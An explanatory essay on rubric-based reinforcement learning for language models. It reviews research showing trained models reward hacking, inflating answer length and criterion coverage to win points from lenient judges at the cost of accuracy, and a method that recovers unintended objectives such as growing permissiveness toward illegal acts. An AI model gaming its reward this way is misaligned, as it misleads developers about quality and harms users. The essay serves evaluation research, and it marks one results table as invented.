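In medicine, grouping the criteria without changing their wording raised the physicians' score from 26.0 to 34.9, recovering about a third of the loss. The full method, which also rewrites each group as a broader requirement, did only slightly better, at 36.8. In science, grouping alone recovered at most 3.2 points, while the rewritten groups recovered 7.5. An answer could still earn more by covering more groups, and the medical answers still averaged 9,800 characters, up from 3,000 before training.

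*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* separates the judge's mistakes from gaps in the rubric. Three strong models from different companies regraded the target's answers by the same criteria. The researchers then looked at the criteria that the training judge marked as met but had marked as unmet at the previous checkpoint (a saved copy of the model during training). When GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, the share of this new credit that all three models rejected rose from 39 to 65 per cent during medical training. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent.

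The better judge didn't solve the whole problem. On the medical run that used it, the three models preferred the trained target on 85.8 per cent of prompts when judging with the rubric, but preferred the untrained one on 78.4 per cent when judging without it. The trained answers were more complete but less accurate, relevant and concise. About 90 per cent of the rubric's weight was on criteria that rewarded including something. The researchers attribute the loss to missing criteria, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to how the criteria add up. Both could be right, since regrouping the same criteria recovered only part of the loss.

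The first of these papers also describes a check that needs no outside judge. The target writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers measure how probable it finds the same answers without the rubric:

Δ = average of [ log π(y | x) − log π(y | x, C) ] per token

where C is the rubric. As Δ approaches zero, the target's ordinary answers become more like those it writes with the rules in view. Across four training runs, Δ had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the three models' score and peaked within 100 steps of it. With the weak judge, the training score kept rising after both had peaked. A developer could use Δ to decide when to stop, but it can't reveal a bad rule, because a target that has fully absorbed one would also have a Δ near zero.

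### Inferring what the training rewarded

All these checks start with criteria that somebody has already chosen. Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, start with the model's behaviour and work back to what its training rewarded. Their system, Obj-Disco, uses the checkpoints from a training run and the reward for each answer. It builds a list of objectives one at a time:

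1. It looks for prompts where the objectives found so far predict the reward badly.
2. A language model reads how the answers to those prompts changed from checkpoint to checkpoint, and describes the main trend in a sentence.
3. The system picks the description that would most improve its predictions of the reward.
4. It keeps the description if several judge models score answers by it consistently and the target's score on it follows a predictable trend over training.

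The result is a short list with weights. To test a list, the researchers trained a new model on it and scored that model with the original reward. The new models earned more than 90 per cent as much reward as the originals. This figure may overstate the match because it compares total reward rather than improvement. If the untrained model already earned 80 per cent as much as the original, a new model that earned 90 per cent would have reproduced only half the gain.

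The human evidence is more modest. People saw an answer from the original trained model and chose the most similar of four other answers. They picked the Obj-Disco model's answer 35.6 per cent of the time and the next best method's 27.1 per cent of the time.

Obj-Disco can find objectives that nobody intended. In one test, the researchers trained a model with a reward meant to encourage helpfulness. The objectives Obj-Disco found in one trial were more specific practical advice (weight 0.35), longer answers (0.27) and "increase permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts" (0.08). It found an unwanted objective in 58.8 per cent of 34 trials, compared with 20.6 per cent for a filtering method based partly on ITERALIGN and 44.1 per cent for a fixed list of 15 objectives. A single run could easily miss the problem, so a developer should run Obj-Disco several times. Keeping the intermediate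 checkpoints also seems to help. In a small comparison, the full system found important unwanted behaviour in three of four trials, while a version that used only the first and last models found it in one.

The developer can compare the discovered objectives with the intended rules. Suppose Obj-Disco finds that the loan model's training rewarded longer explanations (0.50) and asking for missing figures (0.25). Asking for missing figures matches a rule, but no rule calls for longer explanations, so the developer should check whether the judge is biased toward them or the rubric makes it easy for them to earn points. A rule with no match may have failed, or the target may have followed it before training, leaving no change for Obj-Disco to detect. The model that describes the trends shouldn't see the intended rules first, because they may bias its descriptions.

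### A test with five arms

Obj-Disco can suggest what the reward favoured, but not whether the target would have improved as much without the proposer's rules. For that, the developer needs to train several copies of the same target:

| Arm | What the copy learns from |
|---|---|
| No rules | A judge's choices between the copy's own answers, without written criteria |
| Generic rules | The same judge, using a short list such as "be helpful, honest and clear" |
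| Proposed rules | The same judge, using the proposer's rules |
| Human rules | The same judge, using rules from people who saw the same failed answers |
| Proposer's answers | Fine-tuning on the proposer's answers to the same prompts |

Gunjal and colleagues' medical experiments came close to this design, but they used expert answers as the examples to copy and scored the results with rubrics much like those used in training.

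Each arm should have the same computing budget, including the computing used to write rules and judge answers. Judging can take far more computing than training. In the checklist experiments, grading took 92 hours on a machine with eight GPUs, while training each model took about three. The copying arm needs no judge during training, so it can use that computing for more prompts, or to generate several proposer answers to each prompt and keep the best. Copying can be a strong baseline when the answers are selected well. The successful fine-tuning in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used the best of six answers, as scored by the rubric, and it raised the physicians' score to 66.3. But similar training of the 8-billion-parameter model lowered its score on hard science questions by 12 points, so the test should also cover abilities that the rules don't mention.

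If the proposer revises its rules during training, the proposed-rules arm has to include those revisions. *MetaRubric* (2026) retrained a model using only the final version of a rubric that had changed during the first run. On difficult HealthBench cases, this raised the score from 8.83 to 9.04, only 5 per cent of the gain from the full method, which scored 13.02. On a dental benchmark, it recovered 21 per cent of the gain. A good result from the full process therefore doesn't show that its final list of rules will work for another model.

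The test prompts should be new to every arm. In *Autorubric* (2026), training on experts' criteria raised the average rubric score on the training prompts from 0.774 to 0.825, with the largest gains in style, phrasing and format, but the improvement on IFEval, a separate benchmark, was not statistically significant. The loan test could include new questions without an interest rate, other calculations with a missing figure, and questions that include every figure needed.

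The independent judge should be unrelated to the proposer and the target, come from a different model family than the training judge, and grade without seeing the rules. It can also monitor training. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the training judge and a stronger judge from another family grade the same answers every 20 steps, so a widening gap between their scores shows up before the run ends. People should then compare each trained copy's answers with the starting model's, without knowing which is which.

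These results are invented. The first column is the training judge's score under the proposed rules, and the other two show how often each copy's answer beat the starting model's:

| Arm | Training judge's score (%) | Wins, independent judge (%) | Wins, human raters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 48 | – | – |
| No rules | 58 | 57 | 56 |
| Generic rules | 63 | 60 | 58 |
| Proposed rules | 84 | 70 | 65 |
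| Human rules | 72 | 69 | 67 |
| Proposer's answers | 70 | 70 | 61 |

Suppose the developer trained five copies in each arm, using a new set of proposed rules each time, and people compared 200 answers from each copy, or 5,000 in all. If win rates within an arm have a standard deviation of 4 points, the 95 per cent margin of error on the difference between two arms is about 2.31 × 4 × √(2/5), or 6 points. With three copies per arm, it would be about 9 points.

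Human raters preferred the copies trained on the proposed rules 65 per cent of the time, 9 points more than the copies trained without rules. This supports the claim that the rules contributed to the improvement, beyond the effects of extra attempts, a judge's choices and more training. The 7-point lead over copies trained on generic rules suggests that the content of the proposed rules mattered, though this lead would be within the margin of error with only three copies per arm.

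The proposed rules scored 2 points below the human rules, but the real gap could be several points in either direction, so the result doesn't show which set is better or that they are equally good. The proposed rules did 4 points better than training on the proposer's answers, but this is also within the margin of error, so the developer can't yet claim that writing rules worked better. The independent judge rated those two arms equally, but people rated the model trained on the proposer's answers 9 points lower than the judge did. The judge may be responding to the stronger model's style.

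The training judge put the proposed rules 12 points ahead of the human rules, but people saw no such lead. To find out why, the developer can have the independent judge grade the same answers by the proposed rules. If the independent judge gives 75 per cent where the training judge gave 84, the training judge was probably too generous. If it also gives 84, the answers satisfy the rules, but the rules reward something people don't value.

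None of these comparisons shows which rule caused the improvement. To test the rule about missing figures, the developer can train more copies with every proposed rule except that one. If those copies ask for the interest rate as often as copies trained with all the rules, the rule wasn't needed to teach the habit.
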